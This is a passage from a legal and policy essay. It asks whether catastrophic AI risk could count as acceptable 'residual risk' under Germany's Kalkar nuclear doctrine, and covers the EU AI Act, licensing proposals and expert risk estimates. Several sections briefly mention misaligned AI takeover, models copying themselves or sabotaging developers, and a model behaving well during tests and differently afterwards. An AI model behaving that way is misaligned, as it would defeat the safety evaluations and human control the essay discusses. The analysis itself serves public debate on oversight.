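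The AI Act goes further than what Staupe called hidden delegation, because companies decide how much danger the public should bear and officials review their reasons. The companies making this decision profit if they set the level high.

Official technical standards could narrow their choice, but none exist for frontier models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write them. The Commission instead refers companies to the code, although only a harmonised standard would give them a legal presumption that they comply.

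### Essential elements in European law

The EU has its own version of the essentiality doctrine. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature authorise the Commission to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law, but the essential elements of an area must stay in the law itself. The legislature must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegated power, much as Article 80(1) of the Basic Law requires for German ordinances. It can also reserve the right to revoke the delegation or to block what the Commission does with it.

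In 2012 the European Court of Justice applied an earlier form of this rule to border patrols at sea. The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, had used a power to fill in details of the EU's border code. Its rules allowed guards to board ships and take the people on them to a country outside the EU. The court annulled the rules because making them involved political choices between conflicting interests, and because the rules could seriously affect people's basic rights. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a decision about how much catastrophic risk people must accept.

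Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission may change the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, but the threshold largely determines which companies have to assess systemic risk, so changing it can be more than a technical adjustment. If the Commission raised it tenfold to help European companies compete, it would exempt models that the legislature meant to cover, and a court might well consider this an essential change. Lowering the threshold because developers had learned to build dangerous models with less computation would be much easier to defend.

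Article 290 limits what the legislature may delegate to the Commission. It does not apply to the acceptance criteria that companies write under the Code of Practice, because those criteria are not an act of any EU institution. The rule on essential elements therefore does not cover the most important choice, which nobody has formally delegated. That could change if the Commission used its power to approve the code and give it general validity in the Union. The companies' way of setting limits would then have official backing without a vote, and an opponent could cite the ruling on border patrols.

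### The amendments of 2026

Lawmakers could have set a limit when they amended the Act in July 2026, but they mainly simplified the rules and postponed those for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe notes that they did not suspend or defer the existing duties for general-purpose models.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggest that the legislature paid attention to what it was delegating. The Commission may now waive some requirements for high-risk systems, but only where another EU law gives equivalent protection. The legislature also thought it necessary to specify "certain essential elements" of the AI Office's powers over AI systems, such as its inspections and fines. It added no comparable detail about how dangerous a frontier model is allowed to be.

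The legislature did set a firm limit elsewhere. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market an AI system that is intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images if the company has not taken adequate, state-of-the-art precautions. An almost identical ban could cover instructions for a biological weapon. Compliance would be harder to check, since nobody can safely test whether the instructions work, but the existing ban shows that the legislature can define an unacceptable outcome and let companies work out how to prevent it.

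Germany's law implementing the EU AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), dates from 22 July 2026. It covers the responsible authorities, support for innovation, and fines. The Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, supervises certain AI systems in education, critical infrastructure and the management of workers (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). An independent chamber within the agency oversees high-risk systems in areas such as law enforcement, border control and the courts. It must send the Bundestag a yearly report, the first by 31 March 2027. The report need not cover frontier models, because the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models.

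In a resolution on the law, the Bundestag welcomed the aim of an innovation-friendly framework with little bureaucracy. It could have done little about frontier models, because the AI Act largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions. The vote is therefore not evidence that the Bundestag has accepted catastrophic AI risk.

### Decisions in America

Many of the leading AI developers are American, so decisions made in the United States may matter more to Germans' safety than anything the Bundestag does. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress to strengthen oversight of advanced AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

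A California statute of September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but lets them choose their own thresholds. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned companies from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This was closer to Kalkar because lawmakers had set a standard, though an open one, that a company could fail to meet. The governor signed the bill in December only after agreeing on changes that brought it close to the California law, which contains no such ban.

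Companies make most of the decisions. A developer worried about theft or misuse might, for example, delay training its next model or hold back a release until its safeguards improve.

Anyone who fears a catastrophe would welcome such caution, but the company would be free to decide otherwise, and its competitors would not have to do the same. A German minister who decides how much risk a reactor may pose has to answer to a parliament, whereas the head of an AI company answers to a board that the people who bear the risk have no say in choosing.

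### What parliamentarians want

The IPU thinks that elected representatives must help to set the limit, because the limit is "a judgement about what a society is willing to accept". Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about nuclear power in Kalkar, but it demands more of parliament, which must pass a statute and not only hold hearings and debates.

The IPU has also published an issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*, with practical steps for lawmakers. The IPU's main page on AI, *Artificial intelligence*, lists possible "extinction-level events" among the risks. Participants at an event in Geneva in July concluded that democratic institutions should not leave the governance of AI to people with technical expertise (IPU, 2026).

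Other parliamentarians have made related demands. The UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) announced a committee report that called for a new statute and a single AI regulator. The committee's chair said that no country had an adequate approach. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for closer parliamentary scrutiny of AI in public administration and EU democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The European Parliament also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. None of these texts binds companies, and neither did the Bundestag's 1978 resolution on Kalkar.

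### A Kalkar-style statute

A binding law modelled on the Kalkar ruling might start with a vote in parliament on whether to allow AI models above a certain level of capability. A company would then need a licence to train or release one. The law would require every precaution that the state of science and technology demands, and the worse an accident's consequences, the less likely it would have to be. An authority with its own experts would apply this standard to each model and could refuse a licence. The law would also set a date for parliament to vote again. The Kalkar judges did not require this, but the Bundestag's commission of inquiry later proposed it for nuclear power.

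For Germany this would have to be an EU law. Its main advantage would be that politicians who can be voted out would have to approve the risk openly. At present a legislature can treat the risk as created by companies, while the companies can point out that they are obeying the law.

Technical experts have been slow to set rules for AI too, which weakens the objection critics may raise that parliaments are too slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, without a chapter on general-purpose models, and the last rules will not apply until August 2028. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard. Yet the EU legislature took only about eight months to pass the 2026 amendments, and the Bundestag took no longer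 to pass its gene technology law after the Kassel ruling.

Under an open standard, parliament would not have to amend the law for every new model. The burden on companies would then depend on how fast the authority worked, and a licence that took a year would be a heavy burden for those that replace their models every few months. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only bought time. This complaint is weaker against a licence for frontier models, which would affect a few very large companies and not every firm that sells recruitment software.

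Parliaments also lack expertise, as their own organisation admits. The IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), a committee motion from April, notes that more than 60 parliaments have taken significant action on AI but that many have trouble keeping up. Members need experts to estimate the danger, but expertise does not make anyone's willingness to accept that danger count for more. The lack of expertise is therefore a reason to advise members better, as the Bundestag did in 1979 when it put politicians and scientists on the same commission.

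Lack of expertise is a bigger problem for the authority. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. If the authority relied on them, it would be in the same position as the Bundestag was when it received a study of the Kalkar reactor from the research centre that had developed the reactor.

A vague statute could make matters worse. Companies could present their licences as proof that the public had accepted the risk, although legislators had voted only for a phrase. In Germany, the unanimous vote of 1959 later counted as consent to a breeder reactor that nobody had designed at the time. Reactor inspectors could draw on long experience with steel, pumps and valves, but nobody has an accepted method for showing that an AI catastrophe is practically excluded. Under the same statute, a strict authority might therefore refuse every licence, while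 a compliant one might treat whatever the industry does as the state of science.

The legislature can reduce this danger by writing more into the law than the Kalkar judges demanded. It could name the outcomes a company must rule out and require the authority to refuse a licence if the evidence is insufficient. Members would then know that their vote might stop the technology for years, and would have to decide whether they wanted that.

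Even a well-written national statute cannot give consent on behalf of people abroad. The Dutch who lived near Kalkar had no vote in German elections, though their country had at least taken a share in the reactor. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone on Earth. If Congress licensed a model, it would answer to American voters, while Germans would face the same risk without a vote. The Kalkar judges described residual risk as a burden on all citizens, and that burden is easier to accept when those citizens elect the parliament that imposes it.

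This objection also applies to the present situation, because foreigners have no vote in the companies either. A national licence would help them if it made models safer, but they would still need an international agreement to have any say.

### Limits from an international expert body

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to agree on binding prohibitions. A year later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. At the same session, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. If governments created an international body of experts, they would have to decide whether it should only advise them or also set limits.

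Kalkar's reasoning does not prevent a body from measuring what AI models can do and recommending a limit. Radiation protection already works this way. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent organisation of experts, recommends that members of the public receive no more than one millisievert a year from regulated activities. This recommendation is not binding by itself. The EU adopted the limit in a directive, and the Bundestag put it into a statute, though it could have chosen a stricter limit.

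A law that obliged companies to obey whatever limit the body announced next would be different. Benda reported that most German lawyers thought parliament could not hand its power to a standards committee in this way, and a limit on catastrophic risk involves a much larger value judgement than a standard for steel. The Bundestag could transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation by statute under Article 24(1) of the Basic Law, and the missile ruling suggests that the statute could be fairly general. European law is stricter about outside bodies. In the Meroni case of 1958, the European Court of Justice held that the authority in charge of the coal and steel community could give such bodies only clearly defined executive powers, not broad discretion over policy.

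The European Central Bank is the best precedent for giving independent experts a decision that affects everyone. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the bank's independence in 1993, after parliament had amended the Basic Law to allow it, and a treaty made stable prices the bank's main goal. An AI body would need a similarly definite goal. If its task were to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, the experts would be deciding what was acceptable. If it were instead given a list of things that no model may be able to do, the experts would only have to decide whether a model could do any of them, which they could try to test.

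Legislatures could also let the body tighten a limit immediately when new evidence showed that a model was more dangerous than expected, but require a legislative vote for any increase in the permitted risk. A tighter limit restricts companies' freedom, so it too would need a basis in statute. But a company can recover from an unnecessary delay of a few months, while a limit that was too loose could harm the public irreversibly.

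## Whether catastrophic AI risk can count as residual

An authority that licensed frontier models under a Kalkar-style statute would have to decide whether an AI catastrophe is practically excluded and so counts as residual risk. It could decide this only if scientists were able to judge whether a model is safe.

### Whether anyone can judge a model's safety

The German Risk Study of 1979 could estimate the chance of a core melt because a reactor has a known set of parts with known failure rates. The developers of a frontier AI model train it on huge amounts of data, which adjusts billions of numerical settings. They cannot yet work out from those settings what the model will do in an untested situation, and they have no failure rate to tell them how likely it is to pursue a goal they never intended.

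People who warn of AI catastrophes are often vague about how one would happen. Chin (2025) complained of this in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and drew up causal pathways for six kinds of risk. In the pathway for biological weapons, somebody uses a capable model to make a pathogen, releases it, and many people die. An authority could test whether a model gives such help and make the later steps harder, for example by controlling laboratory supplies.

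Other catastrophes might have no single point of failure. Chin notes that in very complex systems small failures can combine into a disaster even though each component seems to work as intended, and an engineer cannot add up failure rates if no part has failed. Chin mapped the pathways but did not try to quantify them. An authority could therefore use them to find weak points, but not to show that a catastrophe is rare enough. Smidt also considered finding weak points the best use of the reactor study.

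In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) still think the nuclear comparison works. They compare a reactor meltdown with a takeover by a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They concede that the sources and likelihood of such a takeover can seem unclear, but argue that regulators can borrow the "safety case" from nuclear power, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method is promising because it does not need a failure rate for every part. But they also complain that AI companies disclose little about their tests, and cite research on Japan before Fukushima, where serious safety problems persisted although everyone followed the formal procedures.

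Evaluators can make a reasonable safety case for a weak model. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged OpenAI's GPT-5 unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself or sabotaging its developer. METR relied largely on the model's limited abilities, and that argument stops holding as models improve. Three months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

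Nobody has a safety case for the AI systems that worry experts most. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026 he wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, and was not clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). Under the German nuclear standard, regulators cannot license a reactor while a necessary precaution is unavailable, and for superintelligence scientists do not know what the necessary precaution would be.

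### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said this in support of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views and that some people put the odds of a catastrophe far higher than Hubinger did.

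Hubinger described the risk from existing models as "low", according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). This is compatible with his estimate for the decade, because he expects much more capable models. But it creates a problem for licensing, because an authority that examines one model at a time might properly approve a long series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, without ever deciding whether the country should continue. Lawrence made a similar complaint about reactors.

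Most surveys give lower figures than Hubinger's. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to its *FAQ*, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5 percent, and 10 percent on one version of the question.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent and more specific estimates. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the estimates rise to 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100.

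The most alarming survey is MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They thought 18 of them had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments continued as before. MIT Sloan describes such risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds", but it also explains that the experts' definition of a catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion. A widespread computer failure could cost that much without killing anybody, and no constitutional court would treat it as equivalent to human extinction.

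### What the estimates are worth

None of these people has observed an AI catastrophe, so their percentages are personal judgements, and they differ widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 attempt to bring together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned experts gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a good record of predicting world events, gave 0.12 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. If engineers disagreed that much about the risk of a reactor vessel failing, they would probably conclude that they lacked a method for estimating it.

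O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for such numbers at all. They argue that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hid how uncertain those researchers were. In mid-2024 they instead asked AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and received 4,260 usable questionnaires. Only 3 percent put existential risk first, while about 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. Overall, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or roughly equalled its risks.

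These answers show that most AI researchers do not spend their time worrying about extinction, but not that they consider it practically excluded. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening. The researchers also answered before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

Critics also attacked the 2023 survey's wording and funding, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. AI Impacts replies that it put the question to every respondent in two ways and got similar answers. This makes it less likely that the wording produced the result, but people can also be consistently wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey of 111 experts, found that those least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with basic ideas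 in AI safety. Learning more might make them worry more, but it is just as possible that people who already worry go on to study the subject.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more substantial objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that even if AI's abilities advance fast, its effects will spread only as quickly as people and organisations change. On this view, reasoning directly from a model's abilities to a catastrophe leaves out everything in between, like calculating the chance of a core melt and forgetting the containment building. The point is fair, but an authority would then have to assess society's resilience, as it would inspect a reactor's containment. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policy to concentrate on strengthening that resilience.

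These criticisms weaken the evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but an applicant for a licence needs evidence that one is extremely unlikely. Showing that nobody knows the probability does not provide that evidence. In the CERN case, the government could rely on physicists who considered the feared scenarios refuted. AI researchers have no comparable refutation, and some of the people who build the models fear a catastrophe themselves.

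### From reactors to billions of deaths

An authority could compare the estimates with the risk it tolerates from reactors. In the example of the burst vessel, it accepted an average of 0.001 deaths per year from one kind of accident. If an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the same average would allow a yearly probability of

*p*(max) = 0.001 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹³

or one in eight trillion. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the limit would be one in 800 billion.

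*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, describes limits that regulators use. The American nuclear regulator requires operators to keep each reactor's yearly chance of core damage below one in 10,000 and its yearly chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. The French limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. British inspectors rely less on numbers and ask operators to reduce each risk until reducing it further would cost far more than the added safety is worth. In all three countries, a public authority decides what risk is acceptable and the operator must prove that the plant complies, whereas AI companies mostly set their own, loosely worded thresholds.

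The AI estimates cover periods of different lengths, so the table converts them into yearly figures, assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same every year. It also treats an existential catastrophe as the death of everyone, which slightly overstates the death toll.

| Estimate | Deaths assumed | Chance per year | Multiple of the limit scaled by deaths | Multiple of the US limit for a large release |
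|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | 8 billion | 1 in 65,000 | 120 million | 15 |
| Median expert, 2026, slow progress | 800 million | 1 in 3,700 | 220 million | 270 |
| Median expert, 2026, rapid progress | 800 million | 1 in 700 | 1.1 billion | 1,400 |
| Concerned experts, 2023 | 8 billion | 1 in 350 | 23 billion | 2,900 |
| Hubinger, 2026 (at least) | 8 billion | 1 in 95 | 84 billion | 10,500 |

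Even the sceptics' estimate exceeds both limits. The comparison in the last column is slightly unfair, because the American limit applies to a single reactor while the estimates cover every AI model in the world. With about 400 reactors worldwide, the same limit would permit a large release somewhere every 2,500 years, and the two lowest AI estimates are below that rate. But a large release does not kill hundreds of millions of people, and the court's sliding scale requires worse accidents to be less likely. An authority that accepted any of these estimates could not call the catastrophe practically excluded.

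The limit of one in eight trillion is nevertheless useless in practice, because no conceivable test could show that a model was so safe. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which is 80,000 times more often than the limit allows. The frequency of such impacts might make a better benchmark. In the Stade case, the judges compared a reactor's radiation with the natural radiation that people cannot avoid, and an authority could similarly require that AI add no more to the risk of extinction than nature does. The sceptics' estimate is still about 1,500 times higher than this benchmark would allow.

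### Why expected deaths mislead

The calculation can also justify far too much risk. On the median expert's estimate for slow progress, AI would cause an average of about 216,000 deaths per year. Some 60 million people die every year from all causes. If AI helped doctors prevent one in a hundred of these deaths, it would save 600,000 people a year. An authority that compared only averages would then have to approve AI despite a 2 percent chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100.

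Averages make sense for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, because gains and losses roughly cancel out over time. Extinction can happen only once, so nothing later could offset it. The average also counts only the people alive when the catastrophe happens. If the authority included everyone who would otherwise have lived later, the loss could become so large that it would have to forbid almost anything even remotely connected to extinction. If it leaves them out, it treats the death of all 8 billion people as only slightly worse than the death of 7.9 billion, although survivors could rebuild only in the second case.

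If AI permanently took control from humans without killing anybody, an estimate of expected deaths would not include that loss, though most people would still regard it as a catastrophe. An authority would therefore do better to name the outcomes it wants to exclude and demand strong evidence against each than to combine them in one average.

### Whether the uncertainty is inescapable

The Kalkar judges called the remaining uncertainty inescapable because human knowledge is limited. Some uncertainty about AI is certainly of this kind, since nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. But misuse for biological weapons and loss of control are recognised dangers, so on Bender's distinction between recognised and unrecognised dangers, nobody can excuse them by pleading ignorance.

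Developers could reduce the uncertainty by waiting. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress increases the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times as high for rapid as for slow progress. A government can't conclude from this that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the risk, because AI might also progress slowly for reasons unrelated to policy. But the experts evidently did not see the risk as fixed, or as something people have to accept.

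Further testing would help with some dangers more than others. Evaluators can repeatedly ask a model for dangerous instructions, and engineers can fix the failures they find. It is harder to test whether a very capable model would resist human control, because it might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. The only certain way to exclude that danger is not to build such a model until somebody knows how to control it.

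If AI would speed up the discovery of new medicines, some people who could have been saved will die during a delay. Marburger's argument that one must also consider the risk of doing without a technology is therefore stronger for AI than for the breeder reactor, which offered only another way to make electricity. But people could keep using existing models, whose risk Hubinger considers low, so waiting would deprive them only of the additional benefit of the next ones.

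Whether these benefits count legally depends on whose estimate of the risk the authority accepts. In Breuer's scheme, a company must avert a danger at any cost, but cost and benefit may limit further precautions. A one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade would surely be a danger. If the sceptics are right, the risk may be small enough for the authority to weigh further precautions against the benefits that would be lost. Neither estimate is low enough to make the catastrophe a residual risk.

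For a single country, however, much of the uncertainty may be inescapable. The farmer at Kalkar could not avoid the reactor's risk, but parliament could. With AI, the Bundestag is closer to the farmer's position. Even if it banned every frontier model in Germany, Germans would still face the risk from models trained in California or China. Only the governments of the countries that build these models can avoid that risk, and perhaps only by acting together.

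### When nobody is left to reconsider

The Kalkar judges held that "all citizens" must bear the residual risk, and they expected parliament to reconsider if its assumptions proved wrong. This makes sense for a reactor. After Fukushima, the Bundestag could close German plants, and the state could compensate the companies. Even if Kalkar had exploded, Germany would still have existed and could have reconsidered its 1959 decision to allow nuclear power.

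The court justified accepting the risk partly by parliament's continuing responsibility. That justification fails if the accident can also end parliament or its power to act. Extinction would leave nobody to reconsider the decision, and people might survive a permanent loss of control but no longer have a parliament whose decisions mattered. The analogy between nuclear power and AI is weakest here, and this difference supports more caution than Kalkar required.

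Smaller disasters might give a warning first. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Some forecasters thought such events would lead governments to act before anything much worse happened. Regulation has often developed this way. Behrens and Özcan mention that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Such a warning could well trigger parliament's duty to re-examine. But it may not come early enough, and a misaligned system capable of a takeover might give none.

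The 2021 climate ruling deals with irreversible harm more directly than Kalkar does. The Federal Constitutional Court held that a law can violate basic rights before any damage occurs, especially if it sets off events that nobody can correct later. It also held that the duty to protect life can extend to future generations, particularly where a process is irreversible. But future generations cannot sue, so someone alive today has to sue over a danger to themselves.

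### A danger that crosses borders

In the climate case, the court held that although Germany cannot halt global warming alone, it must still do its part and work for a solution through negotiations, treaties and international organisations. The court thereby rejected an argument similar to one the government could make about AI, that it owes Germans no protection from an American company it cannot stop. If the judges applied the same reasoning to AI, the government would have to seek international limits on dangerous models, although no court could make other governments agree.

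People abroad might also want protection from AI that Germans develop or support. In July 2025 the Constitutional Court decided a case brought by Yemenis whose relatives had died in a 2012 American drone strike, controlled with help from the US base at Ramstein in Germany. AP's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025) reports that the court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad. But the duty requires a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law, and the plaintiffs lost. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* argues that the court missed an opportunity to apply this test in a later case about German arms exports. A foreigner who fears a German AI model would therefore have little to rely on, particularly if the state had only failed to stop a private company.

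*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) argues that all states already have a duty under international law to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. It bases this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone prevention for lack of scientific certainty if the harm could be irreversible. The paper accepts that scientists disagree on the probability, but considers it enough that most agree it is not zero. That is not enough, since the Kalkar judges accepted that the risk of a reactor accident is not zero either. The argument would be stronger if it relied on serious estimates that put the probability far above any level regulators tolerate elsewhere.

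### What a court could order

Suppose a German citizen complains to the Constitutional Court that the state has failed to protect her from an AI catastrophe. She would have fewer difficulties than the woman who feared the collider. She could cite published accounts of how such a catastrophe could happen and statements by people who build the models, so a court could hardly dismiss her fear as incoherent. It would not count against her that everyone else is in danger too, because the court held in the climate case that a person can be individually affected even if almost the whole population is affected.

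She would probably lose on the merits, because a legislature breaches its duty to protect only if it does nothing or plainly too little. In the climate case, for example, the Federal Constitutional Court said that a law that cut emissions without ever aiming at climate neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable, and that only adapting to a hotter climate would be completely inadequate. Germany had a law with binding targets and had ratified the Paris Agreement, so the court found no breach, even of the duty to prevent threats of "catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions".

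The government would point to the AI Act, which requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The complainant's best answer would be that the Act sets no limit on the risk that may remain, much like a climate law without a final target. But the judges had a scientific basis for demanding climate neutrality, because temperatures keep rising until net emissions stop. They would find it much harder to say what a suitable AI law must aim for while experts disagree about both the danger and the remedy.

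The AI Act is also European law, and it largely prevents Germany from imposing stricter rules of its own. The court could review the Climate Change Act because EU law did not fully determine its contents. For frontier models, the court could at most tell the German government to seek changes to EU law, and it would probably let the government decide which ones.

The climate complainants won on different grounds. The judges found that the law allowed such high emissions before 2030 that the state would later have to restrict people's freedom drastically, and they gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to correct this. Someone could argue that lax rules on AI now will also force the state into harsh controls later, perhaps including the surveillance that the Münster judges feared from plutonium, but this would be harder to show. The climate judges could estimate how much of a limited carbon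 budget the law would use up, while nobody has a comparable way to calculate how much future freedom Germany loses with each new AI model.

Some lawyers think the court went too far even on climate. In an essay in *Das andere Klimabuch* (edited by Benkens, Bojanowski and von Storch, 2025), the Marburg law professor Sebastian Müller-Franken accused it of trying to save the world by court order. He argued that the judges had prescribed both the goal and the means, and that strict German rules achieve nothing if industry moves abroad. He also criticised them for relying mainly on official reports without questioning scientists with differing views at a public hearing. The essay is polemical, but the last criticism would be serious in an AI case, because AI experts disagree far more than climate scientists do and many of the best informed work for AI companies.

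A complainant would have a better chance if she asked the court only to order the government to commission an independent assessment of frontier models and report the results to the Bundestag. Such an order would leave the decision with parliament and would not require the judges to choose between Hubinger and the sceptics. The court would first have to extend the duty to investigate unknown risks to the activities of private companies, because the duty the judges described in the CERN case concerned the state's own activities.
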